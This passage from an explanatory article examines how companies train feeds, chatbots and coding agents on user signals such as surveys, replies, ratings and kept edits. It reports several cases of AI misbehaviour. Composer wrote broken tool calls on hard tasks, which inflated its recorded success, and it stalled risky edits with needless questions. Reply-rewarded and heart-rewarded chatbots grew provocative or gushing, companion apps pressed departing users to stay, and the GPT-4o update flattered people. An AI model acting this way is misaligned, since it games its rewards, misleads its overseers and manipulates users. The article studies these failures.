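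But support departments count a customer's return as a failure. The two rules conflict because they assume different things about who comes back. As with support bots, let p be the share of people helped, and let b and a be the shares of helped and unhelped people who return. Then

return rate = a + p(b − a)

Returns rise with success only if b is greater than a. That is plausible for podcasts. If 60% of people who enjoy a show come back and 10% of the others do, better recommendations will raise the return rate. But most people who fix a broken router have no reason to come back, while many whose router is still broken will try again. If 5% of the first group and 40% of the second return, the assistant from the earlier example that fixes 80% of routers has a return rate of 12% and the one that fixes 50% has a return rate of 22.5%, so a company that trained on returns would choose the worse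 assistant.

Return visits therefore work best as a sign of benefit when the need recurs, such as deciding what to cook or listen to, and when people can easily go elsewhere. Users must also be able to tell whether they were helped. Someone who gets bad tax advice may keep coming back for more until a letter from the tax office reveals the mistake.

Habit is a harder problem, because it can make users return more often even when the need recurs and they have other options. Spotify's approach treats habit as the goal. Its guiding hypothesis, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, is that recommendations contribute to satisfaction by fostering "item-level listening habits". A daily news podcast that someone half-hears on 30 mornings scores 30 days, while a six-part documentary that changes how they think about their work scores about six. Many listening habits are surely good for people, and a daily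 language lesson may be worth more than the documentary. A count of days doesn't measure these differences in value, and it includes days when someone opened the app only because of a notification.

Companies could reduce some of these errors by excluding visits prompted by notifications, or by separating people who return with a new question from those who return with the same one. They would still need to check return visits against another measure. Athey and colleagues could test their index because California had nine years of employment records. Spotify and Pinterest test their early signals only against later activity in the app. Lee and colleagues' comparison across messages would also work here. A company could survey users from several past experiments and check whether the versions that brought more people back also left more people with a good dinner or a working router.

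## Social and video feeds trained on survey answers

Viewers sometimes watch a video to the end and regret it. Watch time and return visits don't reveal this, because the log shows a full viewing and the viewer may well open the app again the next day. YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou therefore ask some viewers what they thought of a video and train their feeds on the answers.

### From a few answers to every ranking

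These surveys cover very few views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that viewers respond to fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, or less than one answer per 10,000 views.

As in web search, a model trained on those few answers predicts the rest from what the company knows about every view, such as how long the person watched, what they usually like and what the video is about. The company then runs the model on each video it might show next and adds the predicted answer to the ranking score, alongside predicted clicks and watch time.

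Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who swipe away at once never see it. If Kuaishou mixed the answers into its other training data, they would have almost no influence, because there are thousands of ordinary views for every answer. Li and colleagues gave the questionnaire its own small set of parameters, then trained the main model to favor videos that viewers had called satisfying.

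They checked the questionnaire against behavior and found that viewing and interaction were higher than usual for videos people called satisfying. This test is slightly odd, since they used the questionnaire because behavior is an unreliable guide to satisfaction.

### Valued watch time at YouTube

YouTube says views fell 20% as soon as its recommendations began to use watch time. Watch time still counted late nights of random videos that people might regret, so the company began to measure what it called "valued watchtime". It asked viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counted the time as valued only if they gave four or five. It also asked why they gave a high or low rating, for example whether the video was inspirational or meaningful. YouTube trained a model on the answers to predict ratings for everyone who hadn't responded, and held back some answers to test it.

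Two of the engineers involved told Arab News that they wanted to prevent the bad feelings that follow hours of uninspired programs. The simplest way to rank videos by valued time would be

expected valued time = expected minutes watched × chance of four or five stars

A video that someone would watch for 20 minutes, with a 30% chance of a high rating, scores 6 (20 × 0.3). A video that they would watch for 8 minutes, with a 90% chance of a high rating, scores 7.2 (8 × 0.9) and ranks higher, although it would rank far lower on watch time alone.

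YouTube still uses satisfaction surveys, and its *Recommendations* page lists them alongside viewing behavior, likes and subscriptions. Its help page gives the system two goals, to help people find videos they want to watch and to satisfy viewers over the long term.

### Meta's survey model for Reels

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for Facebook's short videos. Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer from 1 to 5, and Meta converts each answer to yes or no for training.

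Meta collects only thousands of survey answers a day, so it trains a small model on them rather than a whole recommender. The small model takes the main recommender's predictions as inputs, along with some new information about the viewer and the video, so it mostly has to learn how those predictions relate to the survey answers. Meta then gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and moves those with a low one down.

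| | Earlier rule for guessing interests | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all guesses that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos matched the viewer's interests. Always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. The survey model is about 11 percentage points more accurate than that guess, but more than a third of the videos it predicts to be matches are not.

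In live tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.84% and total engagement rose 5.2%. Meta trained the system to predict these ratings, so one would expect them to improve, and complaints are a more independent check. *USM* (2024) describes another platform where user reports fell 1.75% and dislikes fell 2.57% after it launched a survey model.

What a company learns from a survey depends heavily on which question it asks. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions at Meta, with between 58,872 and 76,263 answers to each. The first was the question about interests, the second was "Was this video worth your time?", and the third asked how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like this one. Without any survey answers, the researchers' model correctly predicted whether people would return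 the next day 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while the other two answers made no significant difference.

Unsurprisingly, people who expect to come back tend to do so. But a company that chooses its question this way may drop "worth your time", which is the closest of the three to a question about benefit. Answers to the question about returning can also reflect habit, just as return visits can. Someone who knows they will be scrolling again tomorrow can truthfully answer "very likely" and still wish they could stop.

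Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the answer about returning. If p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, then

- a video with p above 0.76 gains a fixed bonus, α
- a video with p below 0.38 loses β × (0.38 − p)
- a video in between keeps its score.

In a 14-day live test, "not interested" feedback fell 2.6% and reported content fell 1.4%, while sessions per user rose by only 0.03%. The researchers don't claim any longer-term benefit to users.

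### People who don't answer

To see how nonresponse affects a survey, suppose both assistants in the router example survey all 1,000 of their users, and 20% of the people whose router now works answer, compared with 10% of the others.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from people whose router works | 160 | 100 |
| Answers from people whose router doesn't | 20 | 50 |
| Success rate in the survey | 89% | 67% |
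| True success rate | 80% | 50% |

The survey ranks the two assistants correctly but overrates both, and it shows a gap of 22 points between them when the true gap is 30.

Even the ranking of the two assistants is correct only because people answer at the same rates for both. If only 5% of A's successful users answer, the same share that left a thumbs-up, A's survey contains 40 successes and 20 failures, which gives it a 67% success rate, the same as B's. Randomly assigning users to the assistants wouldn't prevent this, because people still choose whether to answer. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) addresses this problem for A/B tests.

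Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, studied a large recommender at Google where people answered about 2% of surveys. They found that response rates were higher where ratings were higher. A model trained on such answers will tend to overestimate the satisfaction of users who don't respond.

As with late purchases, the usual correction gives more weight to the cases least likely to be recorded:

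weight = 1 / P(answers | what the company knows about the user, the item and the situation)

Suppose A has 600 experienced users, 90% of whom get their router working, and 400 beginners, 65% of whom do. That again makes 800 working routers. This time, 20% of experienced users and 10% of beginners answer the survey, whether or not their router works. The survey collects 120 answers from experienced users, including 108 successes, and 40 from beginners, including 26 successes. The raw success rate is 84%. Counting each experienced user's answer five times and each beginner's ten times gives 540 + 260 = 800 successes out of 1,000, which is the true rate of 80%.

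Christakopoulou and colleagues trained one network to predict both a user's survey rating and the chance that the user would answer at all. They gave more weight in training to ratings from people who were less likely to answer. They also capped the weights, because an answer from someone with a 0.1% chance of responding would otherwise count a thousand times. The cap makes training more stable but leaves some of the bias from uneven response rates. In a live test, signs of dissatisfaction fell most among people who rarely answer surveys and rose slightly among those who answer most often.

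Weighting worked for the experienced users and beginners because the company knew which group each person belonged to, and nothing else affected who answered. It fails in the first router survey because answering depends on whether the router works. The right weights there are 5 for a success and 10 for a failure, but to calculate them the company would need to know how many of the users who didn't answer have a working router, which is what it ran the survey to find out. If it knows only that 18% of A's users answered, it gives every answer the same weight, and the result stays at 89%.

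More information about users helps only as far as it predicts the outcome. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted survey answers so that respondents closely resembled other users in age, region, activity and time on the platform. Two people can match on all of these and still differ in how much they liked a video and whether they answered the survey.

A better repair is to pursue a random sample of the people who stayed silent. 820 of A's users didn't answer. Suppose the company picks 82 of them at random and keeps phoning until it reaches them all. On average, 64 will have a working router. Each person it phones stands for ten silent users, so the estimate is

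(160 + 10 × 64) / 1,000 = 80%

For B, the company phones 85 of the 850 silent users and finds about 40 working routers. That scales to about 400 among all 850, so the estimate is (100 + 400)/1,000, or 50%. This method doesn't require any theory about why people answer. With so few calls, the margin of error is about 7 points for A and 9 for B.

The method depends on the company continuing to call people who don't answer. If it never reaches 20 of the 82, those 20 represent 200 users whose routers might all work or all be broken, which adds 20 points of uncertainty. The method also suits routers better than feeds, since someone who gets a call on Thursday may not remember a 20-second video from Monday. A feed could instead randomly choose a few of the people who ignore a survey, offer them a small payment to answer it immediately, and give their answers extra weight in training.

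### Regret about a video and effects on a life

Even if everybody answered, a question asked moments after a video could only measure how the viewer felt at that point. It can detect regret about watching, but not whether a recipe from the video worked, or whether someone who gave each of 40 videos four stars was too tired to work the next morning. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their question covers a single recommendation, not the whole session.

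Another reason YouTube doesn't rely on satisfaction alone is that people may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, human evaluators judge how trustworthy videos are, and YouTube gives their judgments priority over clicks, watch time and survey answers.

To measure effects on people's lives, researchers have to change what people use and then ask about something other than the product. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, run before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that the groups would differ mainly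 in how long they stayed off.

After the election, the researchers asked how often participants had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Staying off Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. The average change was about as large as if four people in a hundred had felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

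The benefit of leaving Facebook or Instagram was small. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it on them. The experiment therefore mostly compared these platforms with alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers, not with putting the phone away. The averages may hide larger effects in some groups. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations without Instagram, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

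Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and participants knew they were in an experiment, so the results may not hold for other users. Still, the people who stayed off Facebook for five extra weeks felt slightly better, although those weeks look like a total loss of engagement in Facebook's logs.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Deactivation tests the whole platform, so it can't tell engineers which ranking would be better for people. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested rankings directly, without the platforms' help. They recruited 9,386 Americans who installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some participants kept the ordinary feeds. The others got one of five alternatives, assigned at random:

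- more posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- the same, with fewer insults and less outrage
- political posts that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- political posts that a language model expected both parties to value
- extra news from 95 credible sources of varied politics.

Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The broader index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The effect is tiny and only just significant in a study with ten main outcomes, but two earlier experiments with feeds and news subscriptions found shifts of 2.1 and 0.96 points. Daily time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute, and daily time on X rose by about 20 seconds.

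The researchers found no effect on well-being, measured by questions about feelings such as cheerfulness, calm and being rested, but their result doesn't rule out a small effect. Leaving Facebook entirely improved people's mood by only 0.060 standard deviations. Rearranging a feed should have a smaller effect, especially since the change was made on computers and most people scroll on their phones. Only 3,739 participants completed the last survey, though dropout didn't differ noticeably between the groups.

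People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms over the previous two weeks, by 0.038 standard deviations. The feed with extra news reduced polarization the most, by 0.044, but worsened people's reported experiences by 0.068. A system trained on how people rate their feeds might well have learned to remove the extra news. That might have been the right decision, because the news didn't measurably improve what people knew about current events. But the feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults reduced polarization almost as much, by 0.042, without significantly worsening people's experiences. Ratings of individual posts could have shown that people didn't mind this feed, but detecting the change in how they felt about the other party required a survey of their attitudes months later.

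## Chat assistants trained on replies, ratings and conversation length

A chat assistant gets reactions without asking for them because its users reply in words, whereas a video feed has to interrupt people to find out what they thought. Users thank the assistant, correct it, ask again or stop writing, and companies have tried turning all of these reactions into training rewards.

The standard way to train an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. The raters are usually paid annotators who read two answers to a stranger's question and pick the better one. If the question is about a broken router, they can't test the answers on it. Real users can try the advice and give feedback for free, but they mostly react while the conversation is still going on.

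### Rewarding a reply

Meta collected conversations between the public and its chatbot BlenderBot from August 2022 to January 2023 and later released them. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used 3.1 million of the bot's messages to compare several possible rewards. The researchers labeled each message good or bad according to what the user did next, then trained a classifier to predict the label. For each new message, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidates and the researchers kept the one the classifier scored highest.

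Under the simplest rule, a message counted as good if the user replied and bad if the user left. Other rules required a long or joyful reply. Crowd workers compared the resulting messages with the original bot's, and a language model checked them for unwanted traits.

| What counts as a good message | Comparisons won minus lost | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original bot) | – | 17% | 9% |
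| The user replied | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 5 words and sounded joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Rewarding replies raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, the highest for any signal, and crowd workers liked the results no better than before. Pang and colleagues suspect that provocative messages goad people into writing again. Rewarding joyful replies halved the original share to 8.5%. The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 messages per signal. With so few messages, the rise could just about be chance, while the fall is harder to dismiss. No users talked to the modified bots, so the study didn't measure whether conversations got longer.

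In the router example, if the eighth answer fixes the problem and the user leaves, the "replied" rule labels that answer bad and the seven failed answers before it good.

The companion app Chai also rewarded engagement in 2023. Pang and colleagues mention that one proxy for engagement was how often users asked the bot to try again. Such a reward makes more sense in a companion app than in a help tool, because much of a companion app's benefit comes during the session. But the BlenderBot results suggest that a conversation can also continue because it has made someone angry.

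### Meta's AI characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 successive versions of the underlying model with the stated goal of raising engagement.

The main reward comes from a preference model. Annotators see two replies and choose the more engaging one, and the preference model learns to give each reply a score r such that

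P(annotator prefers reply 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of one point means that annotators should prefer the reply about 73% of the time.

Meta supplements this with smaller models that predict what users will do. It tried five signals and kept two: the chance that the user writes again within 10 minutes and the chance of a thumbs-up. These predictions help choose training examples. The system writes several replies to a real message and keeps the highest-scoring one for the next version to imitate.

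Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. "Breadth", which reflects how regularly people used the characters, rose by up to 8.8%. "Depth", the average amount of use among people who used them at all, rose by up to 19.4%. Depth can rise even if nobody chats longer. If half of users chat for 10 minutes and half for 30, depth is 20 minutes, but it rises to 30 if the first half quit. Breadth would then fall, so it makes sense to report both, though neither measures whether the conversations did people any good.

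Version 12 was the exception. The preference model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but depth fell 2.9% and breadth barely changed. On Meta's internal test conversations, the preference model scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Training had produced replies that scored well without being more engaging. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

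Emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12. In one experiment, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps even though emojis were hidden from the preference model, because the model was copying the style of the conversations it trained on. "OMG" appeared in about 4% of replies. Some other changes were improvements, such as a drop in needless refusals on user conversations from over 20% to under 5%.

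Nie and colleagues decided not to use the user signals as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because of version 12 and partly because of how people use the thumbs-up button. Users tend to skip it when the assistant asks a clarifying question and press it when they get a concrete answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups scores a long answer above a useful question. Users also press it as the conversation ends, when both sides say "thank you" and "have a good night", so the model gives pleasantries higher scores too.

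Another Meta team had already tried a direct reward of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's general assistant partly on heart reactions. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often to close a conversation warmly. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them, or roughly 1.3 per thousand messages instead of 1, but its tone became bubblier and its helpfulness scores fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers.

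The model that predicted hearts was very accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave, so better prediction wouldn't have prevented the farewells. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. If a tenth more of a user's first-day messages got hearts, the odds of being active were 8% higher. But these users may have been keener to begin with, like the cooks who save many recipes.

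### The answer with no next message

The text of a user's next message contains more information than a heart reaction or the fact that the user replied. For example, "Not again" and "great, now do the second one" are both replies, but only the second suggests that the assistant's answer was successful.

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested this with a game in which a person describes three to five of ten abstract shapes and a model has to select them. After each round of about 330 games, a copy of the original model read the logs and judged from the player's next words whether each selection had gone well. Approval and moving on to the next shape both counted in a selection's favor. Training on the selections judged successful raised the share of games won from 31% to 82% over six rounds, without any annotators.

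The researchers left out the last selection in each game, about one turn in seven, because no message followed it. They could do without these turns because they used the game's records of who had won, which chat logs don't have, to check that the model was improving.

In the router example, Assistant A answers twice per conversation and Assistant B eight times. Over 1,000 conversations each, users reply to 1,000 of A's answers and 7,000 of B's. A team that trains on both logs therefore gets seven times as many labels from the slower assistant. The 2,000 final answers get no label, although they include most of the answers that fixed a router and most of those that made the user give up.

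| Rule for labeling the last answer | Router works, user leaves | Router still broken, user leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A reply means success | Bad | Bad |
| Silence means success, as with support bots | Good | Good |
| Judge from the next message | No label | No label |
| Check the router | Good | Bad |

In ordinary conversations, even answers that users reply to are hard to learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot logs, WildChat and LMSYS. They read about a hundred conversations closely and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. It was mostly rephrased requests, corrections and complaints. Praise was rare and sometimes misplaced, as when users congratulated a model for answering a request it should have refused.

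The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate answers that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. On WildBench, a test of long, complex requests, Vicuna's score fell from 26 to 21 after training on the LMSYS logs and to 24 after training on the WildChat logs. Mistral's score barely changed with the LMSYS logs and improved with the WildChat logs.

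Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, showing it the complaint each time. Vicuna scored 6.86 on a test of short questions when trained on these rewrites from WildChat, compared with 6.19 when trained on the stronger model's answers to randomly chosen messages. On WildBench, training on the rewrites gave the lower score, 23.4 compared with 28.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid may make a model worse at following detailed instructions. Most of the improvement in their experiments came from copying a stronger model rather than from the feedback.

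Two methods from 2026 turn the user's next message into a score. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) uses keywords in that message to update a stored profile of each user's preferences. "Thanks" and "continue" count as positive, and "incorrect" and "redo" count as negative. If the user changes the subject, the reward shrinks, because that doesn't show whether they were satisfied. Chen's method instead counts moving on as success. This is safe in a game where players go to the next shape once the first is right, but someone who switches from asking about a router to asking about dinner may have given up on the router.

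Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, combine the user's reactions with a check of the final result. They train customer-service agents on simulated users. A language model plays the user and privately labels each of its own reactions. Confirming something or supplying requested information scores +1, a vague reaction 0, and a challenge or a request for clarification −1. Each part of the conversation then gets the training signal

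A = A(outcome) + 0.5 × A(reaction)

where both terms compare an attempt with other attempts at the same task, measured in standard deviations. If half of the attempts succeed, every part of a failed attempt starts at −1. If reactions at a given point are also split evenly between +1 and −1, a part that the user reacted well to ends up at −0.5 and one that the user objected to at −1.5. The agent learns which parts of a failed conversation were worth keeping.

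This raised average success across nine tests from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one, compared with training on outcomes alone. Two telecom tests account for nearly all of the larger model's gain. When the researchers assigned the smaller model's positive and negative reactions at random, its telecom gain disappeared, so the content of the reactions mattered.

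This setup can score the last answer because the test environment's database shows whether the agent changed the right booking or plan, and a simulated user who is finished explicitly closes the conversation, which scores +1. Real users often leave without doing so. For a company whose systems record the refund or the booking, Zhao and colleagues offer a sensible way to combine outcomes with user reactions. For router advice, the score would have to rely on reactions alone.

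A company could instead use another language model to estimate how satisfied the user was with the last answer. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with ratings that 90 Chinese users gave to 6,474 answers about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. Estimates made without information about the user had correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 with the real ratings. Adding a summary of the user's past ratings raised the correlation to 0.36, which still accounts for only about 13% of the variation. Reusing the person's rating of the most similar past answer reached 0.33, so most of the improvement could come from knowing how generously each person rates.

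Training on long conversations can also teach an assistant to prolong short ones. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model partly on tasks where a simulated user withheld details until the model asked for them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The questions became less frequent after the company added two automatic graders to another part of the training. One penalized padding, such as needless follow-up questions, and the other penalized asking for clarification when the model could have answered. Nobody had rewarded the model for longer conversations, but a team that also counted replies as success would have had a reason not to correct this behavior.

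### Apps that argue with a goodbye

If a company rewards replies, a message that persuades a departing user to stay is especially valuable. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a GPT model play the user in conversations on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the app's reply. They collected 200 replies per app, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

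Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, or hinted at something the user would miss by going. Others implied that the character would suffer if abandoned, or pressed the user with questions. Some continued the conversation as though the user had not said goodbye.

A rule like Meta's 10-minute signal would count nearly any response to these messages as a success, even "stop it, I have to go", but would count it as a failure if the user politely closed the app after a friendly farewell. Such a rule gives companies a reason to keep these messages, but that doesn't show that the six apps learned them from engagement data. Their designers could have written clingy characters deliberately, or the underlying models could have learned the behavior from fiction. The audit also used short conversations with a simulated user, and an app might behave differently with someone it has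 talked to for months.

### The ChatGPT update that testers' metrics favored

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On April 28, it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

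The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the ratings probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

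An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Say the total reward is

R = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user rating

where w is the weight on what users like. A candid answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer wins as long as w is below 0.375. If three changes each add 0.15 to w, testing them one at a time will show no problem, but all three bring w to 0.45 and the flattering answer wins. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

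Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on a small share of users, looking at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. The results were good but, as with Meta's Reels surveys, the test partly reused a signal from training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call" and promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

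Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, and believed this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, describes thumbs ratings as something the company already used to teach its models, so the change may have been in how it used them. Dropping the ratings altogether would lose useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

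In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025, it said it cared more about whether users left having done what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It said it also tracked return visits and was working on better ways to measure long-term usefulness.

The same announcement introduced a reminder during long sessions that asks whether it is a good time for a break. Its two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Pressing the second gives a kind of rating, which most conversations end without. OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses these clicks for training. It would learn little about the router from them, because someone who gets a quick answer and leaves never sees the reminder, and someone who does see it may not have tried the advice yet.

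### Advice that people like and would come back for

A 2026 *Science* study by Myra Cheng and colleagues suggests that return visits wouldn't have exposed the flattery either. The researchers first gave 11 language models questions about personal conflicts, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. These included 2,000 prompts based on Reddit posts where other users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On these and on general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did. This is a relative difference, so if people had sided with the user 40% of the time, the models would have done so about 60% of the time.

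More than 2,400 participants then discussed a conflict with either an agreeable AI or a less agreeable one. Some worked from a written dilemma based on the Reddit posts, and others described their own conflict. People who got agreeable answers trusted them more and said they were more likely to return with similar questions. They also became more convinced that they were right and said they were less likely to apologize or make amends.

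A company that trained on ratings or return visits would favor the agreeable AI, assuming in the second case that people came back as they said they would. Participants rated the two kinds of AI as equally objective, so asking users whether the advice was balanced wouldn't have helped. The agreeable models rarely said outright that a user was right. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model replied that the behavior seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

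Becoming surer of oneself is sometimes justified. The researchers at least had a crowd's verdict that the writers of the Reddit dilemmas had behaved badly, but they heard only one side of participants' own conflicts, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Participants also reported their intentions just after the conversation, and some may have apologized later anyway.

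## Cursor's coding agent, rewarded for edits that users keep

A code editor can check whether the code an assistant wrote is still in the project an hour later, while a chat log can't show whether someone apologized to a friend. Cursor makes a code editor and Composer, a model that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on what users do with its work.

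### A new version every five hours

Composer's main training uses simulated coding tasks. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward there depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate the computer than the person giving it instructions, so they add a second stage of training that uses real people:

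1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor turns these responses into rewards. One cycle draws on billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
3. It calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights, and updates them.
4. It tests the new version for significant regressions, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
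5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback is about the version that Cursor is training. Feedback on older versions would make training harder and, the researchers think, more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared the results with the existing model in an A/B test of Composer 1.5.

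| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or margins of error, or say whether the changes are relative. If the changes are relative and 80% of edits persisted before, about 81.8% persist now.

Checking whether users keep an edit has an advantage over the reactions that chat companies use, because even if a user gives up without complaining, the edit is still either in the file or gone. The researchers don't say how long an edit must last to count. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit, and a five-hour cycle is too short to capture what happens to the code the following week.

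### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so these examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

An invented calculation shows why this paid. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and p is the chance of success. The expected reward for trying is

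p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

A discarded example has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0.

| Chance of success | Try the task | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

When the agent's chance of success is below 50%, a broken call does better than an honest attempt. Training never rewards broken calls directly, but it makes the agent less likely to attempt hard tasks, and the agent makes broken calls instead.

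The exploit would also have inflated the success rate in Cursor's records. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 70 have a 90% chance of success and 30 have a 20% chance. A model that tries them all completes 69 on average. A model that breaks its calls on the hard tasks completes only 63, but those 30 tasks disappear from the data, so the recorded success rate rises from 69% to 90%. The data are missing not at random, and the model being graded controls which data are missing.

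Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. As the last column shows, trying is then the better option whenever it has any chance of success.

### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so that part couldn't penalize it for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues say that this incentive never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, and that editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had stepped in. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the behavior, but they haven't published the new formula.

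This is harder to fix than the broken calls, which never help anyone. Some questions are worth asking, and a model punished for every question would guess at what an ambiguous request meant. One possible repair is to score the whole exchange by how it ends, count it as a failure if the requested edit never comes, and subtract a small cost for each question, say 0.1. If an answer from the user would raise the chance of success from p to p′, asking pays when

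2p′ − 1 − 0.1 > 2p − 1

which means that p′ must exceed p by more than 5 percentage points. Asking which of two databases to change would easily pass this test. Asking "Are you sure?" would not.

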